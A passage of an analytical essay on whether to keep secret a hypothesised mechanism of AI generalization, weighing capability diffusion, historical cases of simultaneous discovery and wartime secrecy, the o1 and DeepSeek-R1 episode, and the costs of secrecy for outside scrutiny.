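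A developer can learn from a rival's model without reading a paper about it. If the weights are public, engineers can see how many layers the network has and which of them use attention, and interpretability researchers can look for circuits. If the rival only sells access, engineers can test what the model does well. They can also train their own model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of the capability without revealing where it came from.

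Rivals also learn from the release of a new kind of model that it is worth looking for. Patel suggested that the first company to build a system that learns like a person would show everyone else how to do it. Sutskever thought that the method wouldn't be clear, but that rivals would know something different was possible and try to work out how. He said AI had developed this way so far, with one company making an advance and the others scrambling to produce something similar, as DeepSeek did with R1 after OpenAI's o1.

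Code sometimes leaks as well. Zvi reported in *AI #162* that the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked in the spring of 2026. The leaked code was the software around a model, not the model itself, but developers can use such software to make several of the changes that the alignment researchers of 2022 thought might make capabilities generalize, such as note-taking and memory.

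People take ideas with them when they change jobs. SSI's co-founder couldn't legally take the company's documents to Meta, but he would still know what SSI was working on. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring so many people that the announcements became a running joke online. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared outside safety evaluators might also pass secret technology to competitors. One measure under consideration was to stop evaluators from working for several leading developers at once.

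Short ideas spread most easily. An employee who can't memorize a dataset can still remember Hoffmann's advice to increase model size and training text in equal proportion. If a leading developer found a simple mechanism for generalization, it would struggle to keep it secret for long. Mozilla estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about four months after closed models can. We would expect a short gap like this if methods leak quickly, but independent discovery could also produce it.

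Declining openness makes an outside explanation more useful to companies behind the leaders, but not to the leaders. Companies that are behind can no longer read the leaders' best ideas, so they are less likely to know the explanation already. The leaders may have had it for a year without publishing it, in which case they would gain nothing. Someone deciding whether to publish can't tell whether the leaders have it, because they would be equally silent if they didn't. When developers published most of their research, an idea's absence from their papers was some evidence that they didn't have it, but it is much weaker evidence now.

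### Whose ideas developers try

The fourth premise is that developers would notice the mechanism if someone published it, and would act on it. Byrnes argues that this depends heavily on who publishes it and how. He suspects that someone has already proposed the idea that will bring about the next great change in AI, and that it hasn't caught on because it doesn't work yet, seems implausible or is hard to understand. If an unknown person says this idea is the important one, nobody will listen, even if it's true. But researchers might well listen to a leader in the field giving a keynote at a major conference, someone who controls funding, or anyone who publishes code that matches the best existing systems.

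Byrnes made this argument in response to a proposal that people should call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong evidence that it works in real systems at scale. He thought this would miss some of the most dangerous ideas. He compared current AI to aeroplanes and a future kind of AI to rockets. Early rockets fly much worse than aeroplanes, and for a long time they don't fly at all because nobody has invented the fuel. Inventing the fuel is important progress towards a rocket, but it won't make aeroplanes faster.

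Sutskever's account of the field's history supports Byrnes. He said that in the 1990s some researchers had good ideas but could only test them on small computers, and their demonstrations convinced nobody. Patel pointed out that even the transformer, which came from Google, wasn't famous immediately. It spread as people showed that it worked with more and more computation. Similarly, NVIDIA built its large hybrid models only after academics had spent years improving state space models and testing them at larger sizes.

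AI developers know of Yudkowsky, though not for building leading models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in it and helped DeepMind get funding. People at leading developers would probably read an explanation from him, but they would be less likely to spend money on it unless he or somebody else showed that it worked. A small experiment could be enough to persuade them, and a sceptic would want to see one too.

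### Whether ideas or experiments are scarce

A developer who takes an explanation seriously still needs computing power to test it. Sutskever doesn't consider this the main difficulty. He said that so many companies had copied the same approach that there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He also thought that researchers could test a new idea with fairly little computing power. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimated was equal to about two of today's. He has an interest in believing this, because his company, SSI, has less computing power than its largest competitors. Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending five or six billion dollars a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total.

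In science generally, experiments seem scarcer than ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes experimental validation as expensive and slow. This is only a rough guide to AI research, because AI researchers mostly have to wait for computers, not for processes such as cell growth.

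AI researchers can learn more from the same computers by choosing better experiments. *TastyBench*, a forum post about this skill, describes it as a multiplier on computing power. The post also cites *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development, which argues that limited hardware and the time experiments take will bring sharply diminishing returns unless the choice of experiments improves.

Suppose a developer has a list of 2,000 plausible ideas and can test 50 of them in three months. If it chose at random, an idea from an unknown author would have a 1 in 40 chance of being tested. If AI made the developer's experiments twice as efficient, it could test 100, and the chance would rise to 1 in 20. If efficiency then doubled four more times, it could test 1,600, or most of the list. Gains that large may never come, and AI will also make the list longer. But Anthropic already had about 30,000 AI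 agents doing research and engineering in September 2026, according to Scripps News. A developer with that much help is more likely to test an unknown author's idea than it would have been in 2021, so the fourth premise has become more plausible.

An explanation of generalization could be valuable whether ideas or experiments are scarce. It gives a developer that lacks ideas something new to try. A developer with 2,000 ideas and too few experiments to test them would gain little from another idea, but it could use a good theory to decide which ones to skip. This saves computation only if the developer trusts the theory before testing it thoroughly.

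Experts often disagree about which research is promising. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals for a benchmark called TASTE. At first, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after they discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only the ones they felt confident about. The proposals were for safety research, and theories of generalization might be easier or harder to judge. But a developer's staff could read the correct explanation of generalization and still disagree about whether it was worth testing.

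## How soon developers would find the explanation themselves

A developer that reads a published explanation saves at most *d*, the number of months it would have taken to find the explanation on its own. The third premise in the argument for secrecy, that developers don't know the mechanism and would not soon find it, means that *d* is large.

The saving is often smaller than *d*, because a developer needs more than the idea. Its engineers have to turn the idea into a working system, which takes *k* months, and the system may need computing power or data that the developer won't have for another *r* months. If the engineers can work while they wait, the acceleration, meaning how much sooner the system is ready because of publication, is

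*a* = max(*d* + *k*, *r*) − max(*k*, *r*)

The developer gains the full *d* months if the computers are ready before the engineers are, and nothing if it would have found and built everything anyway by the time the computers arrive.

Suppose the leading developer would find the mechanism in 6 months, needs another 4 months to build something with it, and will get a new data centre in 8 months. A smaller competitor would take years to find the mechanism alone. But it can study the leader's new model when it comes out in month 10 and work out the mechanism 4 months later, so its *d* is 14.

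| Months from today | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the idea itself (*d*) | 6 | 14 |
| Engineering time (*k*) | 4 | 6 |
| Computers available (*r*) | 8 | 12 |
| System ready without publication | 10 | 20 |
| System ready with publication | 8 | 12 |
| Acceleration (*a*) | 2 | 8 |

Publication brings the world's first such system forward by two months and cuts the leader's head start from ten months to four. Someone who expects the first system to be the dangerous one should care mainly about the two months, but the six months of lost head start also matter if they hope the leader will spend that time on alignment.

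Nobody knows *d*. Suppose the person with the secret gives a 50 per cent chance to one month, 40 per cent to a year, and 10 per cent to five years. The average is 11.3 months, and more than half of that comes from the 10 per cent chance of five years. So someone can think developers will probably find the mechanism soon and still expect secrecy to delay them considerably, if the mechanism might be the sort of idea other people miss for years.

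### The transistor and information theory

People who argue about infohazards disagree over how common such ideas are. Some think so many researchers contribute to progress that hiding one person's idea hardly delays it. They can cite the transistor, which John Bardeen and Walter Brattain first built at Bell Labs in December 1947. Their group worried throughout that someone else would patent it first, and physicists at Purdue University were working on similar materials. By the middle of 1948, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker had made much the same device in Paris without knowing about Bell's, so secrecy at Bell Labs would have delayed the transistor by only about six months.

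Others point to Claude Shannon, who also worked at Bell Labs and published his theory of information in 1948. Engineers had assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of equipment. A telephone line could carry Morse code, but most of its capacity would go unused. Shannon measured all messages in bits and the capacity of every channel in bits per second. He proved that suitable encoding can make errors as rare as desired, as long as information is sent at a rate below the channel's capacity. Several groups wanted a replacement for the vacuum tube, but hardly anyone was looking for a general theory of messages, because hardly anyone saw a need for one.

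Other people had worked out more of Shannon's theory than this account suggests. His colleague Ralph Hartley had published a measure of information in 1928, and Shannon's paper mentions that Norbert Wiener and two others had independently found similar formulas for the capacity of a noisy channel. They lacked the proof that codes could reach that capacity almost without error. So *d* was close to zero for the capacity formulas and perhaps many years for the proof, which was the most surprising part of the theory.

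Even if Shannon was years ahead of everyone, he may have brought practical devices forward only a little. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with him, devised a code that adds three check bits to every four bits of data, for a total of seven, and lets the receiver correct any single error. An engineer who had never heard of information theory could do the same with ten bits, by sending the four bits twice, each time with a fifth bit that reveals whether that copy contains an error. The receiver would use the good copy. Hamming's code therefore uses 30 per cent fewer bits. If the cost of hardware halves every two to three years, the engineer without the code could handle ten bits for the original price of seven after 12 to 18 months.

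Shannon's defenders reply that telegraph operators had struggled with noisy lines for most of a century without inventing anything as efficient as Hamming's code, which appeared within a few years of Shannon's theory. They add that designers could use the theory to work out how much better a code could get, so they knew when to keep looking. Later history supports them less. Around 1960 Robert Gallager invented codes that can come very close to Shannon's limit, but engineers made little use of them until the 1990s because decoding them took too much computing power. In the formula, *r* was about thirty years, and it would have made no difference if the idea had arrived a few years earlier or later.

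### How often two people find the same thing

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientists normally make the same discoveries independently of one another. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, 17 involved four, and the rest involved more. Merton thought that many discoveries apparently made by one person should count too, because a rival who was close to the same result had stopped work on hearing the news. He saw a genius as someone who makes many discoveries that other people would have made between them. He and Barber found that other scientists had also made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries.

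Merton's cases are less reassuring about *d* than his conclusion is. About a fifth of them fell within a single year, but in about a third the discoverers were ten or more years apart. His list also can't show how many discoveries have only one discoverer, since he left those out. The historian Derek de Solla Price tried to fill the gap with a thought experiment in which a thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, two men reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three in 61, which is not far from Merton's 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three. Only one man reaches for each of another 368 apples, and nobody reaches for the remaining 368 or so.

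If science works like this, 58 per cent of the discoveries made have a single discoverer, even if no discoverer is special. Price's fit is weak evidence for this model, because other models would produce similar numbers. But the model does show that Merton could be right about genius and secrecy could still work more often than not, because nobody else happened to make the same discovery.

Historians also disagree about what counts as the same discovery. Four scientists announced the conservation of energy between 1842 and 1847, but Thomas Kuhn pointed out that no two of them had said exactly the same thing. A developer might likewise find the profitable part of the mechanism and never notice the part that explains why alignment fails to keep up with capabilities.

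In 2021, when Yudkowsky declined to describe what GPT-like systems lacked, there was a fair case that the mechanism was more like information theory than the transistor, because so much of the field was working on making the same systems larger. The case is weaker now that Sutskever's company is openly looking for a way to make models generalize better. Developers have also given their models long reasoning and forms of memory without Yudkowsky's help. If those were among the things he had in mind, *d* for them was less than five years. By one second-hand account, staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought of getting language models to reason step by step and decided that the idea was an infohazard, shortly before other researchers published it.

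A problem that everyone can see may still take a while to solve. Kaplan's advice to spend extra computation mostly on larger models stood for about two years, a long time in AI, before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it. Any large developer could have checked the advice, and had a lot of money at stake.

Developers could most easily use the parts of a mechanism that improve something they already measure, such as how well a model does on unfamiliar tasks. They also search hardest for those parts, so I expect *d* to be shortest there. Parts that would show people had been asking the wrong question, as Shannon's theory did, might go undiscovered for much longer, but developers would also take longer to use them.

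### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's release of a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 was close to an experiment on *d*. OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, but it announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more of this training and more time to think. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published its R1 model and the method behind it. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

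The method was simple. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes how DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward the model for a correct answer in the right format. The model made several attempts at each question, and the training procedure compared them with each other, so DeepSeek didn't need a second network to judge them. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company therefore trained the final version on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on the best of its own answers mixed with other data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

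DeepSeek had part of this before o1 existed. It had published the procedure for comparing attempts in February 2024 and had built its own base model. It could learn from o1 that long reasoning was worth a large training run, and roughly what kind of training produced it. Moonshot published a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week as DeepSeek. Both companies may already have been close to the method, or o1 may have prompted both to start working on it. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

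OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had proof that DeepSeek had used distillation, training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence", but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. When DeepSeek's researchers submitted their paper to *Nature*, they told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web data, including any AI-written text there. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it was good enough without copying. The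 charge therefore matters less for *d*, since a rival could evidently have reached the same result without OpenAI's outputs.

The method stayed secret for four months after a product had shown that it worked, but OpenAI had been keeping it secret before then. Reuters reported in November 2023 on Q*, an internal OpenAI project that could solve school mathematics problems, and later described the project that led to o1 as a continuation of Q*. DeepSeek's paper came fourteen months after that first report. Fourteen months is the better comparison for someone who withholds the mechanism behind the sharp left turn, because rivals would have no product to study, though even that period began with a leak.

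Publication then helped many people outside OpenAI, and these followers gained the most, as in the worked example. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have been partly inspired by R1. DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, so researchers with modest budgets could try it.

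### The graphite measurements of 1940

Physicists had tried secrecy earlier, at the start of the Second World War. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the episode from their letters and telegrams. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, for years almost alone, but by early 1939 other researchers were studying them too. On 16 March, a French team led by Frédéric Joliot reported in *Nature* that splitting a uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which could split other nuclei. Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had found the same thing and sent off their own papers the same day.

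The Columbia group then offered to hold its papers back if the French would withhold further results. Joliot refused, and in April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Within weeks, physicists in Germany had written to their government about uranium, and a British physicist had decided to warn his. The two groups had made the discovery at almost the same moment, but the Columbia group was willing to keep quiet, so if Joliot had agreed, the German government might have heard much later. A second discoverer shortens *d* for everyone else only if they share what they found. The episode also shows that a publication can draw people and money into a whole field as well as giving them one idea, an effect the formula leaves out.

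Szilard had more success the next year. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The absorption was very low, which made graphite, a cheap form of carbon, a good candidate. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, took Szilard's side, and the figure stayed secret.

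German physicists measured graphite too, decided that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart concludes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, in which case secrecy added years to *d*.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give a different account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Physicists express neutron absorption as a cross section, here in millibarns, and a German calculation put the limit for a working reactor at 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured 9.2 for the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. After subtracting what he thought the impurities absorbed, he estimated about 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1. The modern value is 3.15. Bothe had missed most of the impurities, chiefly boron, which absorbs neutrons very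 strongly.

If Bothe had read Fermi's 1940 figure of 3.0, he could have seen that his sample was the problem. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron in April 1941, a year after Fermi's measurement. In a February 1942 review, the army took the impurities into account and still rejected graphite, because it judged that nobody in Germany could make it purer. American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped arriving in January 1940, and steelmakers needed all the coke Germany had. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite. They succeeded after they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania, and they used the highest wartime priority to take over a manufacturer's production.

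If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans lacked pure carbon more than they lacked the number. Their *d* was about a year and their *r* was longer than the war, so publication would have helped them little or not at all. A defender of Weart's view could reply that a government that knew in 1940 that pure carbon worked might have tried harder to get some. Park and colleagues' evidence on coke makes that hard to believe for Germany, but Weart points out that French, British and Soviet scientists also passed over carbon. Keeping the result secret probably delayed at least one ally, the British.

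Another idea kept secret in 1940 was reached independently within weeks. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper suggesting that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new element that would also split, and Szilard persuaded him to withhold it. In July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed much the same route in a report for the German army. The idea followed naturally from published physics, but using it required a reactor, which the Germans never built.

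### AI systems as discoverers

All these estimates of *d* come from a time when only people made discoveries. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and some of those solutions are direct evidence about how long a secret can last.

One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method that students learn takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the list's length. Computer scientists had improved on it so little that they assumed no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption with an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's Claude, that lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers,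 that would save about 1 per cent of the steps if everything else were equal, so the result matters for theory but not for practical software.

The ideas behind Claude's algorithm had been published years earlier. It adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Other researchers had already shown that a fast enough way of finding selected entries in such a product would also solve 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. For human specialists, *d* was at least several years and might have been decades, because many of them thought the assumption was true. Less than a month after the algorithm became public, other researchers produced *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026).

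The other case shows that a rival may need only a rumour. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. It set its newest model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later, some 10,000 AI agents working together had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. The rumour was inaccurate. It was about Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked with AI models for most of a year and had solved a related problem about fluids without friction.

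OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams also drew heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published. Most mathematicians in the area had been using other methods.

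Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compares this with computer security, where the rumour of a bug can now be enough for somebody's agents to find it. He asks whether news of an unpublished proof will likewise prompt companies to spend millions of dollars to get there first. After OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, Anthropic's Claude Mythos also solved the problem, often by a different route, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two teams who gave the same OpenAI model the same open problem in cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart in August 2026.

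In Price's orchard, where each apple is a discovery, AI adds more hands. If three hands reach for each apple on average instead of one, only 5 per cent of the apples go untouched, and the share of discoveries with a single discoverer falls from 58 per cent to 16 per cent. The hands are also less independent than Price assumed, because many belong to copies of the same model. These copies may all make the same discovery within hours of each other, or all miss it.

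Obscurity also protects an idea less than it used to. A model that draws on the whole literature can pick up the kind of neglected idea that worries Byrnes, regardless of who wrote it, as OpenAI's agents apparently did with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy.

A mechanism of generalization is harder to find than a solution to any of these problems. Mathematicians had stated each problem exactly, but nobody has stated exactly what a theory of generalization should prove. A computer can check a proof in hours, whereas a developer would have to test a theory of generalization by training models, however well AI helps it choose the experiments. The rumour about the mechanism is also vaguer, since Yudkowsky has said nothing about his ideas that an AI system could use as a starting point. So *d* has probably fallen by much less for the mechanism than for a famous conjecture.

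A shorter *d* doesn't make publication proportionally safer, either. Suppose AI makes all research three times as fast, so that developers would find a mechanism in 8 months instead of 24. Publishing it saves them at most 8 months, but alignment researchers would have done as much work in those 8 months as they used to do in 24. The loss of alignment research is therefore the same. It is smaller only if AI speeds up the search for the mechanism more than it speeds up work on alignment.

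## What secrecy costs in outside scrutiny

The argument for secrecy starts from the premise that the secret explanation is correct. If it is wrong, it doesn't matter how soon developers would find the mechanism. Secrecy makes this premise hard for anyone to test.

When researchers publish a theory, other people can look for mistakes in the reasoning, find out whether somebody has already tried it, and run experiments. Hoffmann's team could find the mistake in Kaplan's scaling advice because Kaplan's team had published its methods. Yudkowsky may be right about all of his ideas for how to reach AGI, but he has kept them private, so only the people he has told can correct him.

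When a result is kept secret, outsiders can't check it. The person claiming it may go on being wrong for years, and anyone who hears the claim has to decide how much to believe it without seeing the result.

### Millidge's case against habitual secrecy

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has worked at Conjecture, described the claimant's problem in a 2023 essay. When he joined the field he accepted that researchers should keep potentially dangerous ideas secret, and he changed his mind after seeing how this worked in practice. He doesn't reject the concept of an infohazard. He writes that someone who finds a way to train AI 100 times faster should generally not share it. But he thinks people should call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

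- It advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The field doesn't already know it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

Byrnes objected to the second condition, because an important idea may not work at first. A full account of the mechanism behind the sharp left turn would probably fail the fourth condition, because it should also help explain why alignment falls behind.

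Millidge mainly objects that secrecy cuts off feedback. Many clever ideas in machine learning fail when tried, and some that sounded foolish have worked very well, so experts can't judge an idea just by hearing it. Testing one takes experiments, which are fiddly and slow. He says people in alignment often have neither the skill nor the wish to run them, and some look down on such work because it resembles capabilities research. As a result, the person with the idea doesn't test it or show it to anyone who would.

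That person may not even find out whether the idea is new, because searching the literature properly is tedious and has little point once you've decided not to pursue the idea. Millidge says he has often heard people describe an idea as extremely dangerous, then learned what it was and recognized it from work published years earlier. It wasn't better known because researchers had tried it with mixed results. People who never discover this come to think that dangerous ideas are easy to have, so they overrate the next one too.

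A gap in the literature can mislead them in the same way. Researchers seldom publish failures, so a simple idea that nobody seems to have tried may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned. Millidge compares capabilities research to an efficient market, in which so many people are hunting for good ideas that an outsider is unlikely to find one they have all missed. He also offers what he calls a highly uncharitable analogy, a party where socialist intellectuals all say they have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to start them. Without evidence, the guests have no reason to believe one another. One of them might still be right, since studying the evils of capitalism may have taught him how to get rich, just as worrying about dangerous AI might teach someone how to build it.

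Secrecy also brings status, because someone who claims to have a dangerous idea seems clever and responsible. Others can't challenge an idea they haven't seen, whereas traders who think a share is overpriced can bet against it. Leaders can defend a decision by citing reasons too dangerous to share, and a cynical leader could use the same excuse to stop staff from telling each other what they know about him. Millidge doesn't think bad faith usually causes these problems, though, and most of the mistakes he describes are honest ones.

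His evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't say how many ideas he saw or how many were worthless. He also saw only the ideas people eventually showed him, and they may have been more willing to share harmless ones. If the second-hand story about Conjecture is true, its staff kept quiet about step-by-step reasoning, which became one of the most useful techniques in the field. Even so, the lack of feedback is a good reason for people with secret ideas to be less confident in them. Someone who has kept a theory of generalization secret since 2021 has missed five years in which other people might have tested it.

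### Whether a few people can find the key idea

Millidge also thinks strong secrecy rests on a wrong picture of science, in which one genius solves the problem and everyone else matters little. He accepts that some researchers achieve far more than others, but says that in almost every field many people contribute to progress, and nobody can pick them out beforehand. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries. If physicists had shared theoretical work only among professors at a few elite universities, he would have had nothing to build on. If only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to know about advances in machine learning, most of the people who have since improved it would never have entered the field.

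In a forum discussion of the essay *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, one participant replied that the distribution of ideas matters, not the distribution of people. Quantum mechanics, general relativity and the training of deep networks by gradient descent each grew from a compact founding idea. Finding that idea took an unusual intuition about where to look, and a small group could do it. Developing its consequences took far more work, but the work was comparatively straightforward and many people could do it at once. If such an idea leaked, developers could do the remaining work themselves, so publishing it would be dangerous.

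Another participant thought this undervalued the labour. Steelmakers succeeded long before anyone had a good theory of steel, and biologists took a long time to work out what followed from Darwin's correct theory. The participant added that deep learning had surprised people on LessWrong, and at MIRI in particular, who had expected logic and strong theoretical foundations to matter most. Much of the progress came instead from adding computation and data.

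Compact ideas like Shannon's theory show that one person could have the mechanism, but they don't make any particular claimant more likely to have it. That person would also still need feedback. Shannon could check his theorems by proving them, and he published the proofs. A theory of how AI generalizes is partly about what real networks do, so even a genius would have to test it on them or let somebody else test it.

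Yudkowsky's public record is a further reason for doubt. He was sceptical of neural networks for years and has since admitted that this was a mistake. A MIRI employee defended him on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, saying that the mistake had never mattered to his main argument. By the employee's account, Yudkowsky has always been fairly agnostic about how people will build AGI and is confident only about the outcome. He will share his guesses about the method, but he says they are much more likely to be wrong than right.

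This is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's warning, but it weakens the first premise. The ideas he declined to describe in 2021 were about the route, and if his guesses about the route are usually wrong, these probably are too. The employee added that he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky, who may trust some of his own guesses much more than others.

### What became of MIRI's private research

MIRI's own research is a rare example of a large secret project whose outcome is known. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that people could align, and in 2018 it adopted its policy of keeping most results private. In December 2019 it called its progress steady but its concrete results disappointing. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the work.

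Soares gave a fuller account in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). He wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before somebody built AGI. Some staff left, others tried new approaches, and a few kept trying to rescue the old one. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it.

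Years later, the employee who defended Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that MIRI's research push had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have been thinking of its last phase or of what came directly after it. He counted MIRI's work on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals, as a great success, and MIRI had published much of that work. This contrast is weak evidence, because he also said that MIRI's larger and vaguer projects fail more often, and the private research push was both.

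So a group with talent, money and several years of privacy can pursue a theory of intelligence and end up without a usable result. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million on all its work in 2020, and its leaders were confident enough in this research to make it their largest focus. Their failure is relevant to estimating the chance that a secret theory is correct. But ambitious research done in public often fails too. Soares didn't blame secrecy, and MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of other people's published alignment proposals.

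The failure of MIRI's project is very weak evidence about whether the work was dangerous. MIRI was trying to build AI that people could align, and an idea that didn't help with that might still help a developer make AI more capable. MIRI hasn't released the research, so outsiders can't tell whether it contained a capability insight, a useful dead end or nothing at all. Yudkowsky described his ideas about AGI almost a year after the project had failed, so those ideas may have had little to do with it.

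The episode also counts somewhat against Millidge's claim that people who overclaim face no penalty and get no correction. MIRI's leaders lost faith in their own secret project and told their donors so. They could do this because they had set a goal and could see they weren't approaching it. Somebody who only has a theory about other people's AI systems has no such goal to measure progress against.

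A secret project's reported successes are harder to rely on. According to one forum commenter, Soares said the private approach had solved the original form of a problem MIRI had worked on in public, which is roughly how an AI could trust the successors it builds. He hadn't published the solution, so outsiders couldn't check it. The commenter was sure Soares was telling the truth, and he may well have been, but Soares could still have been mistaken about whether the solution worked.

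### How far a listener should believe a secret

Suppose 2,000 researchers have thought hard about how AI capabilities generalize, and 100 of them have a correct mechanism. Suppose 80 per cent of those 100 say sincerely that they know something they can't share, and 20 per cent of the other 1,900 say the same because they believe a theory that is wrong. These numbers are invented for illustration.

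| | Have a correct mechanism | Don't have one | Chance that one of them has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Claim to have a secret mechanism | 80 | 380 | 17% |

A listener who hears the claim should therefore raise their estimate from 5 to about 17 per cent. The claim is evidence because people who have a mechanism are four times as likely to make it. But most people who make it are wrong, because far more people lack a mechanism than have one.

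Now suppose that all 2,000 publish their best account instead, and that reviewers pass 80 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the others. Then 80 correct accounts and 95 incorrect ones pass, so an account that passes has about a 46 per cent chance of being right. Passing review raises that chance much more than the author's claim did, because reviewers pass wrong theories less often than authors believe their own wrong theories.

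A listener might also have both the researcher's claim and the result of a review. If the 460 researchers who claimed to have a secret then published it, 64 of the correct accounts and 19 of the incorrect ones would pass review, so an account that passed would have a 77 per cent chance of being correct. An account that failed would have a 4 per cent chance, slightly lower than before the researcher had said anything. These figures assume that reviewers are no easier or harder to fool when the author is confident. As long as the account stays secret, the listener's estimate should stay at 17 per cent, even if the same person repeats the claim.

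The result depends heavily on how many people without a mechanism claim to have one. If status tempts 60 per cent of them to believe they do, as Millidge's argument suggests it might, the claim raises the estimate only to 6.6 per cent. The result also depends on the starting estimate, which one forum commenter put close to zero for any particular AI researcher, because many people in the field say they have important secrets and none of them has built AGI. If one researcher in a thousand has a correct mechanism, and false claims are as common as first assumed, the claim raises the estimate only to 0.4 per cent.

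A listener who puts the first premise in the argument for secrecy at 17 per cent and each of the next three at 80 per cent should put the chance that all four hold at about 9 per cent, down from 41 per cent when the first was also at 80. The claimant can be more confident because they have seen the mechanism, though the 380 people in the example who were sincere but wrong had also seen their own mechanisms.

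A defender of secrecy can reply that this treats honest people badly. Someone who has found something dangerous may be unable to explain the danger without revealing what she found. If listeners discount what she says, she must either publish or accept an undeserved loss of reputation, and researchers who foresee that choice may avoid dangerous subjects altogether. A critic of MIRI's secrecy answered that people can usually give some evidence without technical detail, for instance by citing historical cases or by letting someone both sides trust examine the idea in private.

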